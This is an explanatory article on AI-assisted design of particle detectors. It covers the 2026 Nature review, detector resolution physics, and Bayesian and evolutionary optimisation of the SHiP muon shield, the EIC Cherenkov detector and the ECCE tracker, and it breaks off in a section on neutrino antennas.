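# AI-designed particle detectors and the 2026 Nature review of AI experiment design

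## The Nature review and the problem of designing a particle detector

A particle detector records the passage of subatomic particles and measures properties such as their momentum and energy. The largest ones surround the collision points of accelerators and weigh thousands of tonnes. They contain many layers of sensors, magnets and absorbing material, and designers had to choose a technology, size and position for each layer. Since 2017 physicists have used artificial intelligence for parts of this work. In this field, the term covers statistical search methods, evolutionary algorithms, neural networks and, most recently, language models. In most of these projects, a program proposes a design, a simulation predicts its performance, and the program uses the resulting score to choose its next proposal.

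On 2 September 2026 *Nature* published "Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence", a review of such work across physics. Its authors include Mario Krenn, professor of machine learning in science at the University of Tübingen, Lukas Heinrich of the Technical University of Munich, Jonathan Klimesch of Tübingen, and Philipp Haslinger, who works on quantum technology and electron microscopy, according to the article *Sztuczna inteligencja pomoże projektować eksperymenty naukowe?* on the Polish science news site KopalniaWiedzy.pl.

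Krenn came to the subject as a student in Vienna, when Krenn's research group could not find an arrangement of laboratory components that would show the quantum effects it was after. Krenn described the components mathematically and spent a few hours writing a program to search through combinations of them. By the next morning the program had proposed a solution, Krenn recalls in the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, and it turned out to be right.

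### What the review reports

The University of Vienna describes the review's finding in strong terms, saying that in various areas of physics AI can propose experiments that give more precise results than those designed by humans. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (2026) has a similarly enthusiastic tone. Adrien (2026) is more careful in *L’IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues*, an article for the French site Techno-Science, which says that in several of the reviewed works the AI's configurations match or beat those of specialists, and that laboratories went on to build some of them.

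Adrien does not identify the proposals that reached the laboratory, and nothing in the press coverage indicates that a particle detector was among them. It would be a little surprising if one were, since a student can rearrange an optics table in days, whereas a collider detector takes decades. Adrien lists four fields: quantum optics, particle detectors, antennas for neutrinos and gravitational-wave detectors. For gravitational-wave detectors, Quanta Magazine quoted an estimate that the AI's ideas would have made the LIGO observatory 10 or 15% more sensitive from the start. The claim that "AI designs match or beat human ones" covers all four fields together, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true of particle detectors.

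The coverage also differs on how far along the detector work is. Adrien writes that physicists have already applied the approach to particle detectors. KopalniaWiedzy.pl lists them, along with gravitational-wave detectors and fusion reactors, among the areas where AI may come to play a significant role. The two descriptions are consistent if the applications so far are mostly simulation studies.

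One of HotHardware's examples is about operating an instrument rather than designing one. At Fermilab, near Chicago, researchers on the Mu2e experiment, which looks for muons turning into electrons, use AI to adjust the controls of their apparatus in real time. People settled the layout of that apparatus years ago.

Adrien and KopalniaWiedzy.pl also report limits. People still choose the scientific question, the practical constraints and the measure of a good solution. A design that looks excellent on paper has little value if nobody can manufacture it or if small imperfections ruin it. A program can also produce a set-up that performs well without any explanation of why it works. KopalniaWiedzy.pl notes that a quick analysis is sometimes enough to check whether a proposal is interesting, but at other times only a deeper analysis shows that the experiment could give interesting results, and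 even then the reason is hard to explain simply. An unexplained advantage is probably harder to accept in a detector that several thousand people will depend on for decades than on an optics table.

### How detectors measure momentum and energy

How detectors work determines what a design program can change and what it gains by doing so. General-purpose collider detectors such as ATLAS and CMS, at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), consist of nested subsystems. Hirschauer (2024), in *Calo Lecture 1*, explains that inner trackers measure each charged particle several times without destroying it, and outer calorimeters then absorb the energy of most particles, destroying them in the process. The trackers come first because a calorimeter on the inside would leave them little to measure.

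A tracker records a charged particle's position at several points, and software joins the points into a path. Silicon sensors locate each point to 10 micrometres or better, while wire chambers, in which the particle ionises a gas, locate it to 50–100 micrometres, according to the Particle Data Group's *Particle Detectors at Accelerators* (2026), a standard reference.

Each sensor added to a tracker provides another position measurement but also deflects the particles passing through it. Lecture slides from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, give an example with sensor planes 10 centimetres apart, each measuring position to 10 micrometres. Two such measurements determine the slope of the path to about 0.14 milliradians. A silicon wafer of typical thickness deflects a particle of 1 GeV (a gigaelectronvolt, roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass) by a random angle of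 about 0.7 milliradians, five times as much. The deflection is inversely proportional to momentum, so it equals the measurement error at about 5 GeV. Below that, making the sensors thinner helps much more than making them more precise.

To get momentum from a path, physicists add a magnet. The textbook chapter *Detector systems* defines a spectrometer as a magnet together with tracking detectors that determine a particle's momentum from the curvature of its path. The relation takes two lines, which the Politecnico di Torino's *Theoretical Section* sets out for a pion in a uniform field. The magnetic force on a charge q moving at speed v at right angles to a field B is qvB. It always acts sideways, so it supplies the centripetal force for motion in a circle of radius r:

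qvB = mv²/r, and therefore p = mv = qBr.

With p in GeV, B in tesla and r in metres, this becomes p ≈ 0.3 B r for a particle with the charge of an electron or proton. Here p is only the component of momentum transverse to the field. A particle that also moves along the field follows a helix, as Klute explains in the MIT lecture *L10.2 Instrumentation*, and the angle of the helix gives the component along the field.

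In a magnetic field of 1 tesla, a 10 GeV particle follows a curve with a radius of 33 metres. Over a path one metre long, its track bulges away from a straight line by 3.75 millimetres. Three sensors with 10-micrometre precision, at the start, middle and end of the path, measure that bulge to within about 12 micrometres, or 0.3%. At 100 GeV the bulge is ten times smaller but the error in micrometres is the same, so the relative error rises to about 3%. By contrast, the relative precision of calorimeters improves as the energy rises, according to lecture slides from Queen Mary University of London.

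The bulge grows in proportion to the field and to the square of the path length. Doubling the length of the tracker therefore improves the momentum measurement fourfold, compared with twofold for doubling the field. But a longer tracker pushes everything outside it further out, and the cost of the calorimeter and the magnet rises with their volume.

A calorimeter measures a particle's energy by absorbing the particle. When a high-energy electron enters dense material, it radiates photons, which turn into pairs of electrons and positrons. These radiate more photons, and the cascade, called an electromagnetic shower, continues until the material absorbs what is left. Hadrons, such as protons and pions, interact through the strong nuclear force and start a messier shower, in which part of the energy goes into processes that leave no signal. In both cases the signal is on average proportional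 to the energy of the incoming particle.

Some calorimeters are homogeneous, meaning that the whole volume is a crystal or liquid that both absorbs the shower and produces the signal. Others are sampling calorimeters, which alternate plates of a heavy absorber, such as lead, with layers of an active material that alone produces the signal. Sampling calorimeters are less precise, but they are much cheaper for large volumes and easier to divide into small cells.

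The standard formula for the resolution, meaning the relative spread σ/E of repeated measurements of the same true energy E, has three terms:

σ/E = a/√E ⊕ b ⊕ c/E.

The symbol ⊕ means that the terms add in quadrature, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. The stochastic term, a, comes from random variation in the number of particles in a shower. That number is roughly proportional to E, but its fluctuation grows only as √E, so the relative fluctuation falls as 1/√E. The constant term, b, covers errors proportional to the energy, such as those from uneven material and faulty calibration. The noise term, c, is mostly electronic noise, which is the same size whatever the particle's energy and so matters most at low energies.

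The Particle Data Group gives the energy resolution of the CMS and ATLAS electromagnetic calorimeters at the LHC, with E in GeV. The resolution is 3%/√E ⊕ 0.5% ⊕ 0.2/E for the CMS crystals and 10%/√E ⊕ 0.4% ⊕ 0.3/E for ATLAS, which uses a sampling design of lead and liquid argon.

| Energy of electron or photon | CMS | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GeV | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 100 GeV | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 GeV | 0.5% | 0.5% |

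CMS is about twice as precise at the lower energies, but its advantage is gone at 1,000 GeV because the constant term dominates in both detectors. The stochastic term depends on material and geometry, which a program can vary. In a sampling calorimeter, it is roughly proportional to √(t/f), where t is the thickness of the plates and f is the fraction of the energy that the active material picks up. Halving the plate thickness at the same f therefore reduces the term by about 30% but doubles the number of layers to read out. In calorimeters for electrons and photons, the constant term depends mainly on how precisely people build, calibrate and maintain the calorimeter. A simulation of a perfectly built detector includes little of this error, so the gain from an AI design in such a simulation may be smaller in a real detector at high energies.

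### Design by hand

According to the *Detector systems* chapter, choosing and configuring detectors often requires compromises between competing goals. For most of the field's history, physicists have made these compromises by judgement. *Designing particle physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (Figalli, Qasim and colleagues, 2026), a short review in *Frontiers in Physics* that is separate from the similarly titled *Nature* review, describes the usual procedure. Experts choose a layout by hand, program it into a simulation, look at the predicted performance, change something and repeat. The process takes many years. Physicists conceived ATLAS and CMS in the 1980s and then revised them for decades.

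Designers have to simulate the detector because it does not exist yet. By far the most common tool is Geant4, a program that follows each particle through the detector in small steps and uses random numbers to determine what happens at each one. Its simulations of electromagnetic showers are typically highly accurate. Those of hadron showers are less certain, though the Particle Data Group considers them accurate enough for most design optimisation. The simulations also take a lot of computing time. Figalli and colleagues say that each evaluation of a design requires billions of particle trajectories, and they count simulation speed among the main bottlenecks even when people do the designing.

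Physicists have mostly relied on what Figalli and colleagues call low-dimensional scans because simulating each design takes so much computation. A team picks one or two quantities, such as the thickness of the absorber plates and the spacing between them, tries a handful of values for each, and keeps the best. Trying ten values for each of two quantities means simulating 100 designs, but with six quantities it means a million, so teams don't scan all six. They leave the other four at values an expert chose, and if the best plate thickness depends on one of those four, the scan can't reveal it.

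Separate groups also design different parts of the detector, such as the tracker and the calorimeter, and make decisions largely independently. Figalli and colleagues argue that, as a result, nobody typically optimises the detector as a whole. This complaint has some basis in physics. Tracker material sits in front of the calorimeter, and the Particle Data Group lists dead material there among the contributions to the calorimeter's stochastic term, so adding a tracker layer can degrade the calorimeter's measurements. About 70% of hadron showers begin in the inner, electromagnetic part of the calorimeter, so design choices made for electrons and photons also affect measurements of protons and pions.

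Jets are an even better example. A jet is a spray of particles from a single quark or gluon. Charged particles typically carry about 60% of its energy, photons 30% and long-lived neutral hadrons only 10%. Up to several hundred GeV, the tracker measures the charged particles far more precisely than the calorimeter does. If software could match every track to its deposit in the calorimeter, and use the calorimeter only for the remaining energy, a hadron calorimeter with a resolution of 55%/√E would be enough for a jet resolution of 19%/√E. Real detectors fall short of this because deposits overlap and the software assigns some of them to the wrong particles. Smaller calorimeter cells reduce these errors. A team that optimises the calorimeter's resolution for single pions alone may therefore not get the best jet resolution.

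This process has produced good designs, including ATLAS and CMS, the detectors that found the Higgs boson. Experts also know a good deal that never enters a simulation, such as which supplier can deliver and which cable will not fit. The case for automation is that experts spend years examining very few designs, and stop there more for lack of time than for reasons of physics.

### The problem in formal terms

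To give the task to a program, someone has to write it down without appeal to judgement. Figalli and colleagues do so as follows. A detector D is a list of components,

D = {C₁, C₂, …, C_N},

where each component is a tracking layer, a section of calorimeter, a timing plane or something similar. The number N is not fixed in advance. Each component has its own list of parameters,

Cₙ = [p₁, p₂, …, p_K],

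and the length K of that list can differ from one component to the next.

The parameters can be continuous, discrete or categorical. A continuous parameter, such as the thickness of a plate, can take any value in a range. A discrete parameter, such as the number of plates, is a whole number. A categorical parameter is a choice among options with no natural order, such as lead or tungsten. The list [tungsten, 40 plates, 2.5 millimetres] could describe a simple sampling calorimeter. A program can change the thickness by a tenth of a millimetre and test whether the design improves, but it can't make a similarly small change from lead to tungsten.

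A score function S(D) then assigns each detector a single number, and the task is to find

D* = argmax S(D),

the design with the highest score among those that satisfy the constraints. Limits on power, space, radiation damage and the amount of material all belong to the constraints, and so do rules about where components may sit.

Most of the difficulty lies in defining and computing the score, S. To compute it, a team must simulate the particles and the signals they leave, reconstruct tracks and energies from those signals, analyse the reconstructed events as the eventual experiment would, and account for the cost. An error in any of these steps leads to an error in the score. Someone also has to decide how much to pay for better resolution, and whether electrons matter more than jets. Figalli and colleagues state that S encodes prior assumptions about which measurements are most valuable.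 Two groups with different physics interests would write different scores and get different "best" detectors, and neither would be wrong. A team that prefers not to commit to one set of weights can instead look for the Pareto set, the designs that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, and leave the final choice to a committee.

The score is also noisy. Because the simulation draws random numbers, running it twice on the same design gives slightly different scores. If a calorimeter's measurements follow a bell curve, 5,000 simulated showers determine its width to about 1%, so a half-per-cent difference between two designs would be lost in the noise. A program that tries thousands of designs and keeps the top scorer therefore tends to pick one that scored well by chance or because of errors in the simulation. Simulating the winner again with new random numbers corrects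 for chance, but not for errors in the simulation.

### Parameter tuning and layout search

The formal statement covers two tasks of very different difficulty. In parameter tuning, people have already fixed the layout, so N and each component's place in the list are constant, and the program looks for the best values. In layout search, the program must also choose which components to use, how many, and where to put them. Adrien makes the same distinction when explaining what is new in the *Nature* review, contrasting a classical method, which looks for the best values of several parameters, with a more ambitious one that can also select, connect and place the elements.

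Tuning is easier than layout search because all candidate designs have the same parameters. With eight thicknesses to choose, each design is a point with eight coordinates. Nearby points usually perform alike, so a few trials give information about many untried designs. In a layout search, adding a component adds coordinates, so a design with six layers and one with seven are points in different spaces. A program needs a new definition of "nearby" before it can use results from one to predict how the other will perform.

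The boundary between tuning and layout search is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A team can include some layout search in a tuning problem by starting with too many layers and letting the thickness of any layer shrink to zero, which in effect removes it. This only works for layouts that the starting template already contains. Such a study can fairly be called "layout search" up to a point, so it helps to check in each case what the program was free to change.

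A small example gives the scale. Suppose a tracker has 50 slots along the beam, and a team can afford 10 identical sensor layers. The number of ways to fill the slots is

50! / (10! × 40!) = 10,272,278,170,

or about 10 billion layouts. At one minute of simulation for each, a single computer would need some 19,500 years to try them all. A thousand computers would still need nearly 20 years, and one minute is generous for a realistic simulation.

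Placing ten identical layers in fixed slots is also a very simple version of the problem. If each layer can use any of three sensor technologies, the number of layouts is multiplied by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and checking them all on one computer would take more than a billion years. If the layers are identical but their number can vary, each of the 50 slots is either full or empty, which gives 2⁵⁰ possible layouts, or about a million billion. These figures leave out the thickness of the layers, the magnet and the calorimeter behind them.

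The problem is easier than these figures suggest in one respect. A physicist would reject most of the 10 billion layouts at a glance, such as those with all ten sensors bunched at one end, and many of the rest would perform almost identically. A search only has to find a good layout, and it can use each trial to learn where good ones are likely to be. Every method that physicists have tried on detectors, from statistical models of the score to programs that add one component at a time, searches this way, using thousands of simulations or fewer instead of billions.

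In a problem of realistic size, nobody can show that a proposed detector is the best one, even though the "argmax" in the formula denotes the best one. Researchers can show that it scores higher than a reference design, a layout that people drew up or that already exists, when both go through the same simulation and the same score function. This comparison tends to favor the program, because the program optimized only S, while the people who drew the reference design were usually also trying to satisfy requirements that S does not include.

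## Tuning magnets, mirrors and trackers with Bayesian optimisation, 2017 to 2022

Bayesian optimisation is a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of computing and the search program receives only a score from the simulation. In 2017 physicists applied it to a set of magnets at CERN, and in 2019 to a particle-identification detector for a planned American collider. In 2021 a team working on a tracker for the same collider had to satisfy several goals at once and chose an evolutionary search instead.

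### Choosing the next design

Filatov, Baranov and colleagues (2017), in *Gaussian Processes and Bayesian Optimization*, describe the method as a cycle:

1. Simulate a few designs, often random ones, and record their scores.
2. Fit a surrogate, here a fast statistical model of the score, to the record.
3. Use the surrogate to find the most promising untried design.
4. Simulate that design.
5. Add the result to the record and go back to step 2.

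The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It forecasts the score of every untried design, μ, with an uncertainty, σ, on the assumption that similar designs have similar scores. Suppose scores vary around 90 with a standard deviation of 10, and a team has simulated one design, which scored 100. For a very similar design, whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with the known one, the forecast is 99 with an uncertainty of 4.4. For a very different design, with a correlation of 0.1, the forecast is 91 and the uncertainty is almost 10, about what it was before the simulation.

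With n simulated designs, the same reasoning gives

μ(D) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(s − m)

σ²(D) = v − kᵀK⁻¹k.

m and v are the mean and variance of scores before any simulation, and s is the list of n known scores. The list k holds the covariances between the new design D and each simulated design. The n × n matrix K holds the covariances among the simulated designs. Simulation noise adds a term to the diagonal of K.

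The program then needs a rule for picking the next design. This rule is the acquisition function, which combines the forecast and its uncertainty into a single number. A common choice is the expected improvement over the best score so far, S*:

EI(D) = E[max(S(D) − S*, 0)] = (μ − S*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − S*)/σ.

E is the average over all scores possible under the surrogate. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. A score below S* counts as zero rather than as a loss, because the team can keep the design it already has.

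Suppose the best score so far is 100. A safe design, similar to ones the team has already simulated, has a forecast of 101 with an uncertainty of 1. An unfamiliar design has a forecast of 99 with an uncertainty of 8. The safe design has an 84% chance of beating 100, but usually by very little, so its expected improvement is 1.1. The unfamiliar design has only a 45% chance, but when it beats 100, it does so by an average of 6 points. Its expected improvement is 2.7, so the program simulates it first. If it scores badly, the forecasts for similar designs fall, their uncertainties shrink, and the search moves elsewhere.

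Finding the design with the highest expected improvement requires its own search, since expected improvement can have many peaks. But this search uses only the surrogate, which for a few hundred designs is far faster than a detector simulation.

### Sweeping muons aside at SHiP

The SHiP experiment (Search for Hidden Particles) at CERN will send 400 GeV protons into a dense target. Physicists hope that some collisions will produce unknown particles that hardly interact with matter, and that a few of these will decay inside a long evacuated vessel behind the target. Because a few such decays would be enough for a discovery, the physicists aim to have no background events.

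An absorber behind the target stops most ordinary particles but not muons. Muons don't interact through the strong nuclear force, and they are too heavy to radiate energy as readily as electrons do, so they can cross many metres of iron. Two unrelated muons that cross the vessel at the same moment can look like the products of one decay. Each burst of protons produces about 10¹¹ muons (Kurbatov, Ratnikov and Ursov, 2024, *Multi-parameter detector optimization*), and the shield has to reduce that number about a millionfold.

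Since more iron would not stop them all, SHiP's designers use magnets to push the muons sideways. The most energetic muons reach about 350 GeV. In a field of 1.7 tesla, such a muon curves with a radius of nearly 690 metres, so a shield 35 metres long displaces it by only 0.9 metres. Slower muons bend far more, which causes a different problem. Magnetic field lines form closed loops, so every magnet also has a region where the field points the opposite way. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's page *myon shield* explains that this return field can bend muons that were already leaving back into the detector. A series of magnets can deal with both kinds of muon, but its best shape is hard to guess.

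According to *Physics Instrument Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the first shield designs found with Bayesian optimisation appeared in a 2017 paper by Baranov and colleagues. In an October 2017 talk, *SHiP shield optimization*, Filatov described the problem as eight magnets with seven dimensions each. The reference design was one that physicists had worked out by hand.

Lantwin (2018), in *Optimisation of the SHiP muon shield*, gives the function that the search minimised:

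f = (1 + exp[10(W − W₀)/W₀]) × (1 + Σχ).

W is the weight of the shield and W₀ is the weight of the reference design. Each muon that reaches a test plane behind the shield adds a penalty χ, between 0 and 1, that depends on where it crosses. Kurbatov and colleagues, who later used a similar function, explain that muon positions are more sensitive to small changes in the flux than a simple count of muons. Any shield above 3,000 tonnes received a penalty of 10⁸, which in practice ruled it out.

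Simulating a single burst of protons in full would occupy 1,600 processor cores for a month, according to Jacobsson (2022). The team therefore cut its sample of 17.8 million muons to 485,000, mainly by dropping slow ones, and simulated up to 100 shields at once. The results were also very noisy. Lantwin notes that changing the random seed lets entirely different muons through, and that nearly identical shields can perform very differently.

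Filatov reported that 5,000 designs had yielded a shield 25% lighter than the reference, with similar performance against muons. Lantwin's comparison the following March shows the same weight saving.

| | Reference design | Optimised design |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 1.8 tesla | 1.7 tesla |
| Length | 34.60 m | 34.82 m |
| Weight | 1,720 tonnes | 1,280 tonnes |
| Muons getting through, reduced sample | 27 ± 5 | 22 ± 3 |
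| Muons getting through, full sample | 70 ± 15 | 42 ± 6 |

At Filatov's price of about $4,000 a ton, the lighter shield would save nearly $2 million. The lower field is also useful, because 1.8 tesla is the limit for magnets of this kind. The evidence for a lower muon flux is weaker. The count in the full sample fell by 40%, but the drop of 28 muons has an uncertainty of about 16, so much of it could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that the new shield weighs a quarter less and lets through no more muons than the old one.

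The size of the saving probably depends partly on the formula. The first bracket of f equals 2 at the reference weight and 1.08 at 25% less, and it can never fall below 1. The formula therefore strongly rewarded removing the first quarter of the steel, but barely rewarded removing more.

The collaboration kept revising the design. *The SHiP experiment at the proposed CERN SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2021) describes a shield of six magnets, also designed with Bayesian optimisation, that has 42 parameters and weighs about 1,400 tonnes. By then the team had adjusted the simulated muon flux to match measurements. In 2020, Shirobokov and colleagues used the shield to test a gradient-based search.

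### Mirrors and aerogel for the Electron-Ion Collider

The Electron-Ion Collider, planned at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, will collide electrons with protons and heavier nuclei. Physicists there will need to tell pions from kaons. A pion and a kaon with the same charge and momentum leave the same curved track, but the kaon is heavier and so moves more slowly.

A ring-imaging Cherenkov detector measures this difference in speed. A charged particle that moves through a transparent material faster than light does in that material emits a cone of light. The angle θ of the cone satisfies

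cos θ = 1/(nβ),

where n is the refractive index of the material and β is the particle's speed divided by the speed of light in a vacuum. A mirror focuses the cone to a ring on an array of light sensors. The slower kaon makes a slightly smaller ring. At 14 GeV, in a material with a refractive index of 1.02, both cones have an angle of about 11 degrees, and they differ by less than 3 milliradians, or about a sixth of a degree.

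One material cannot cover the whole range of momenta. Slow particles emit light only if the refractive index is high enough, but a high index makes the light cones from fast pions and kaons harder to tell apart. The collider's dual-radiator detector therefore combines a few centimetres of aerogel, a very light porous solid, with a gas tank 1.6 metres long. Both send their light to the same mirrors and sensors.

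Cisbani, Del Dotto and colleagues (2019), in *AI-optimized detector design for the future Electron-Ion Collider*, tuned eight parameters of this detector. Three describe the radius and position of the mirror, three the position of the sensors, and two the refractive index and thickness of the aerogel. To score a design, the team computed the separation between pions and kaons,

Nσ = |θ_K − θ_π| √N_γ / σ_θ.

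The numerator is the difference between the average angles multiplied by the square root of the number of detected photons, N_γ. The denominator, σ_θ, is the spread in the angle measured from one photon. More photons increase the separation because the errors of the single measurements average out. A separation of 3 means the average angles lie three standard deviations apart.

The team computed this separation at 14 GeV for the aerogel and at 60 GeV for the gas, and scored each design by the harmonic mean of the two values. Separations of 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of only 1.7, so the program could not get a high score by neglecting one of the materials.

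Simulating and analysing one design took about ten minutes on one core. Trying every combination of ten values for each of the eight parameters would have taken 38 years on 50 cores. The Bayesian search simulated 20 designs at a time and met its stopping criteria after about 55 rounds, or 1,100 designs, using roughly 180 core-hours. A random search was still far from the optimum after 2,000 designs.

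| | Reference design | Optimised design |
|---|---|---|
| Separation at 14 GeV (aerogel) | 3.0 | 3.16 |
| Separation at 60 GeV (gas) | 2.8 | 3.30 |
| Score (harmonic mean) | 2.9 | 3.23 |
| Aerogel separates by at least 3 up to | 12.5 GeV | 13.5 GeV |
| Gas separates by at least 3 up to | 58 GeV | 64 GeV |

The score rose by 11%, well above its statistical noise of about 2%. Most of the gain came from the gas. The aerogel figures are slightly inconsistent, because the reference design has a separation of 3.0 at 14 GeV in one comparison but falls below 3 at 12.5 GeV in the other. The practical value is also smaller than the percentages suggest, because the detector's goal was to separate pions from kaons up to about 50 GeV, and the human design already did that in simulation. The new design adds a margin, which could be useful because the simulation left out background from the other particles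 in a real collision.

The search ended with five of the eight parameters at the edge of the ranges that people had set. The mirror radius reached its maximum of 3 metres, and the aerogel reached its maximum thickness of 6 centimetres and its maximum refractive index of 1.03. One of the five, a sideways shift of the sensors, has almost no effect on performance. For the other four, values just outside the permitted ranges may give an even better detector, and Cisbani and colleagues advise the detector's developers to take this into account.

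After the search, Cisbani and colleagues also used the surrogate to estimate how far each parameter could move before performance changed significantly. The mirror radius, for example, could be anywhere between 296.2 and 300 centimetres. Engineers need to know these tolerances before building, and a search that returns only the best design does not provide them.

### The ECCE tracker and its Pareto set

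In the later rounds of the Cherenkov study, better performance in the gas meant worse performance in the aerogel, a trade-off that a single score does not show.

The ECCE consortium proposed a general-purpose detector for the same collider. *AI-assisted Optimization of the ECCE Tracking System at the Electron Ion Collider* (Fanelli, Papandreou and colleagues, 2022) describes the optimisation of the detector's tracker, which surrounds the collision point inside a 1.5-tesla magnet. The team set separate goals for reducing the relative error in momentum, the error in angle, and the share of tracks that the software failed to reconstruct. It expressed the two errors as ratios to those of a baseline tracker, so a value below 1 was an improvement.

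Suppose tracker A has a momentum error of 0.80 and an angular error of 1.05, and tracker B has 0.95 and 0.90. Neither is better on both measures. Tracker C, with 0.97 and 1.10, has larger errors of both kinds than either A or B, so there is no reason to build it. A and B *dominate* C, and the Pareto set consists of the designs that no other design dominates.

To find this set, Fanelli and colleagues used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm. It works on a population of designs, in this case 100 trackers, and each generation has four steps:

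1. Combine and alter existing trackers to produce new ones, here 30 at a time, and simulate them.
2. Pool the old and new trackers and sort them into ranks. The first rank holds the trackers that no other dominates, the second those that only the first rank dominates, and so on.
3. Fill the next population from the best rank downwards until it is full.
4. If a rank does not fit completely, keep the trackers whose results differ most from their neighbours', so that the population covers the whole range of trade-offs.

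The team measured progress by the hypervolume, which is how much of the space of possible results the Pareto set dominates. When the hypervolume stops growing, further generations are unlikely to help much.

Bayesian optimisation can also handle several goals, but the consortium was preparing a proposal and needed a method it could set up quickly and run in parallel for different technologies. Evolutionary search needs no surrogate but requires more simulation. Each tracker required 120,000 simulated pions at 0.2 seconds each, or nearly 7 core-hours. A complete search took about 10,000 core-hours, enough to simulate about 1,500 trackers.

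In the main version, the program could vary eleven numbers: the radii of two cylindrical gas detectors and the positions of nine silicon disks along the beam. Neighbouring disks had to be at least 10 centimetres apart. The number of disks and the type of sensor stayed fixed during each search. To compare technologies, people set up a separate search for each combination of them, looked at the resulting Pareto sets, dropped some combinations and started again. The physics, detector and computing teams made the final choices together.

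A later version had nine parameters, including the angle of the cone that supports the inner tracker. *Design of Detectors at the Electron Ion Collider with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists the cone's contents as copper, plastic insulation, carbon fibre and cooling water. These materials deflect particles before the outer layers can measure them. The new layout, called projective, places the material more nearly along straight lines from the collision point, so it affects only particles that leave within a narrow range of angles.

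Fanelli and colleagues tested both layouts on simulated decays of the D⁰ meson into a pion and a kaon. The resolution on the meson's mass was more than 10% better with the projective layout. They used only decays in which at least one particle entered the region where they expected the new cone to help, so the gain across all decays would be smaller.

Both layouts came out of the AI-assisted process, so this figure also does not compare an AI design with a human one. The team did compare the layouts with its own preliminary concept and found better momentum resolution in most directions. But over the same months the simulation had become more realistic and the engineering limits stricter, so it is hard to tell how much the algorithm contributed. Reviewers later chose ECCE's proposal as the reference design for the collider's detector, now called ePIC.

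### Too many parameters

Gaussian processes become slow as the number of simulated designs grows. The formulas for μ and σ require the inverse of the matrix K, which has a row and a column for each of the n designs. The standard calculation takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n², so 5,000 designs take a thousand times as long and a hundred times as much memory as 500.

Problems with more parameters need more designs, because the surrogate's forecasts are only good near designs the team has already simulated. The distance between two random points varies by about half its average value in a square, but by only 9% in a cube with 42 dimensions, one for each parameter of the later SHiP shield. Almost every untried design in such a cube is about equally far from all the simulated ones. The forecast for most untried designs is therefore close to the overall average, with a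 large uncertainty, and the expected improvement gives little guidance on where to look next.

When Kurbatov and colleagues optimised the 42-parameter shield with an ordinary Gaussian process, the search began to beat random guessing only after 900 rounds, and a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could manage only about 1,800 rounds. They then tried two modified surrogates. One assumes that only a few parameters matter much, and it found promising regions after about 200 rounds. The other bases each prediction on the nearest simulated designs instead of the whole record, which allowed the team to continue to 5,000 rounds. The resulting shield let through 2.5 times fewer muons than one adapted by hand, at nearly the same weight.

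The SHiP team had already tried other surrogates in 2018. The two searches in Lantwin's comparison used random forests and gradient boosting. These methods combine many decision trees and cope better with long records, but their uncertainty estimates, which the acquisition function depends on, are usually cruder. Figalli and colleagues conclude that Bayesian optimisation works best with a low to moderate number of continuous parameters.

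### Choices that people had already made

That restriction is one reason these studies improved human layouts instead of replacing them. All three tuned parameters. The SHiP program could lengthen a magnet but not replace it with a superconducting one. The Cherenkov program could not change the refractive index of the gas, because that would have required a pressurised tank. A choice between technologies is also awkward for a Gaussian process, which needs a measure of how similar two designs are.

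An optimised design can also depend heavily on the conditions that people set. When SHiP had to shorten its shield from 35 metres to 30, Kurbatov and colleagues first shrank every magnet of the earlier optimised design in proportion, and the muon flux rose fourfold. The first magnets no longer bent the fastest muons far enough, so these muons flew into a gap in the fourth magnet instead of its steel. The team then adjusted the design by hand, keeping the first three magnets at their original length and shortening only the last three. This halved the rate of these fast muons compared with the scaled shield, and the team then started a new search.

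People's choices mattered in the ECCE study too. The earlier searches could not have found the projective layout because they fixed the angle of the support cone at 36.5 degrees. The program found a better value only after the team made the angle a parameter.

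## Evolving the shape of neutrino antennas, from 2018

The evolutionary search for the ECCE tracker moved layers whose shape people had fixed. A project based at Ohio State University has used a similar method to change the shape of a single component, the radio antenna that detects neutrinos in Antarctic ice. Neutrino antennas belong with particle detectors, though Adrien lists them separately, because the ice acts as a calorimeter's absorber and the antennas read out the signal.

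### Radio pulses from neutrinos

Neutrinos interact so weakly that nearly all of them pass through any detector unnoticed. Those with ultra-high energies, above about 10¹⁸ electronvolts, are also very rare. Physicists have to monitor many cubic kilometres of material to have a chance of detecting one. Polar ice is suitable because radio waves travel roughly a kilometre through it before they fade much.

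When such a neutrino hits an atomic nucleus in the ice, it starts a shower of secondary particles. The shower sweeps up electrons from the ice and loses positrons to annihilation, so it carries excess negative charge. This charge emits a cone of Cherenkov radiation at radio wavelengths. Deep ice has a refractive index of 1.78, so the cone's angle is 56 degrees by the formula given earlier.

The physicist Gurgen Askaryan predicted this effect in the early 1960s. A shower in ice is about ten centimetres across. At longer wavelengths, the waves from the excess electrons add up in step, so the power of the pulse grows with the square of the number of electrons. A neutrino with ten times the energy therefore produces a pulse about a hundred times as powerful.

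The Askaryan Radio Array (ARA) searches for these pulses with groups of antennas in holes near the South Pole. Some antennas respond to vertically polarised waves, whose electric field points up and down, and others to horizontally polarised waves.

### What the antenna has to do

An antenna's gain in a given direction is its sensitivity in that direction relative to a hypothetical antenna that is equally sensitive in all directions. For an antenna without losses, gain averages exactly 1 over all directions, so more gain in one direction means less in another. A good design therefore has its highest gain in the directions the pulses usually come from. At these energies the Earth blocks neutrinos from below, so most detectable ones arrive from above or near the horizon.

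The antenna also needs a wide bandwidth because a short pulse contains many frequencies. GENETIS, the Ohio State project, has simulated its antennas from 200 to 800 megahertz, or wavelengths in air from 1.5 metres down to 37 centimetres. A thin rod works best at wavelengths of about twice its length. Two cones placed tip to tip cover a wider range, and ARA's vertically polarised antennas have this shape, built as cages of metal bars.

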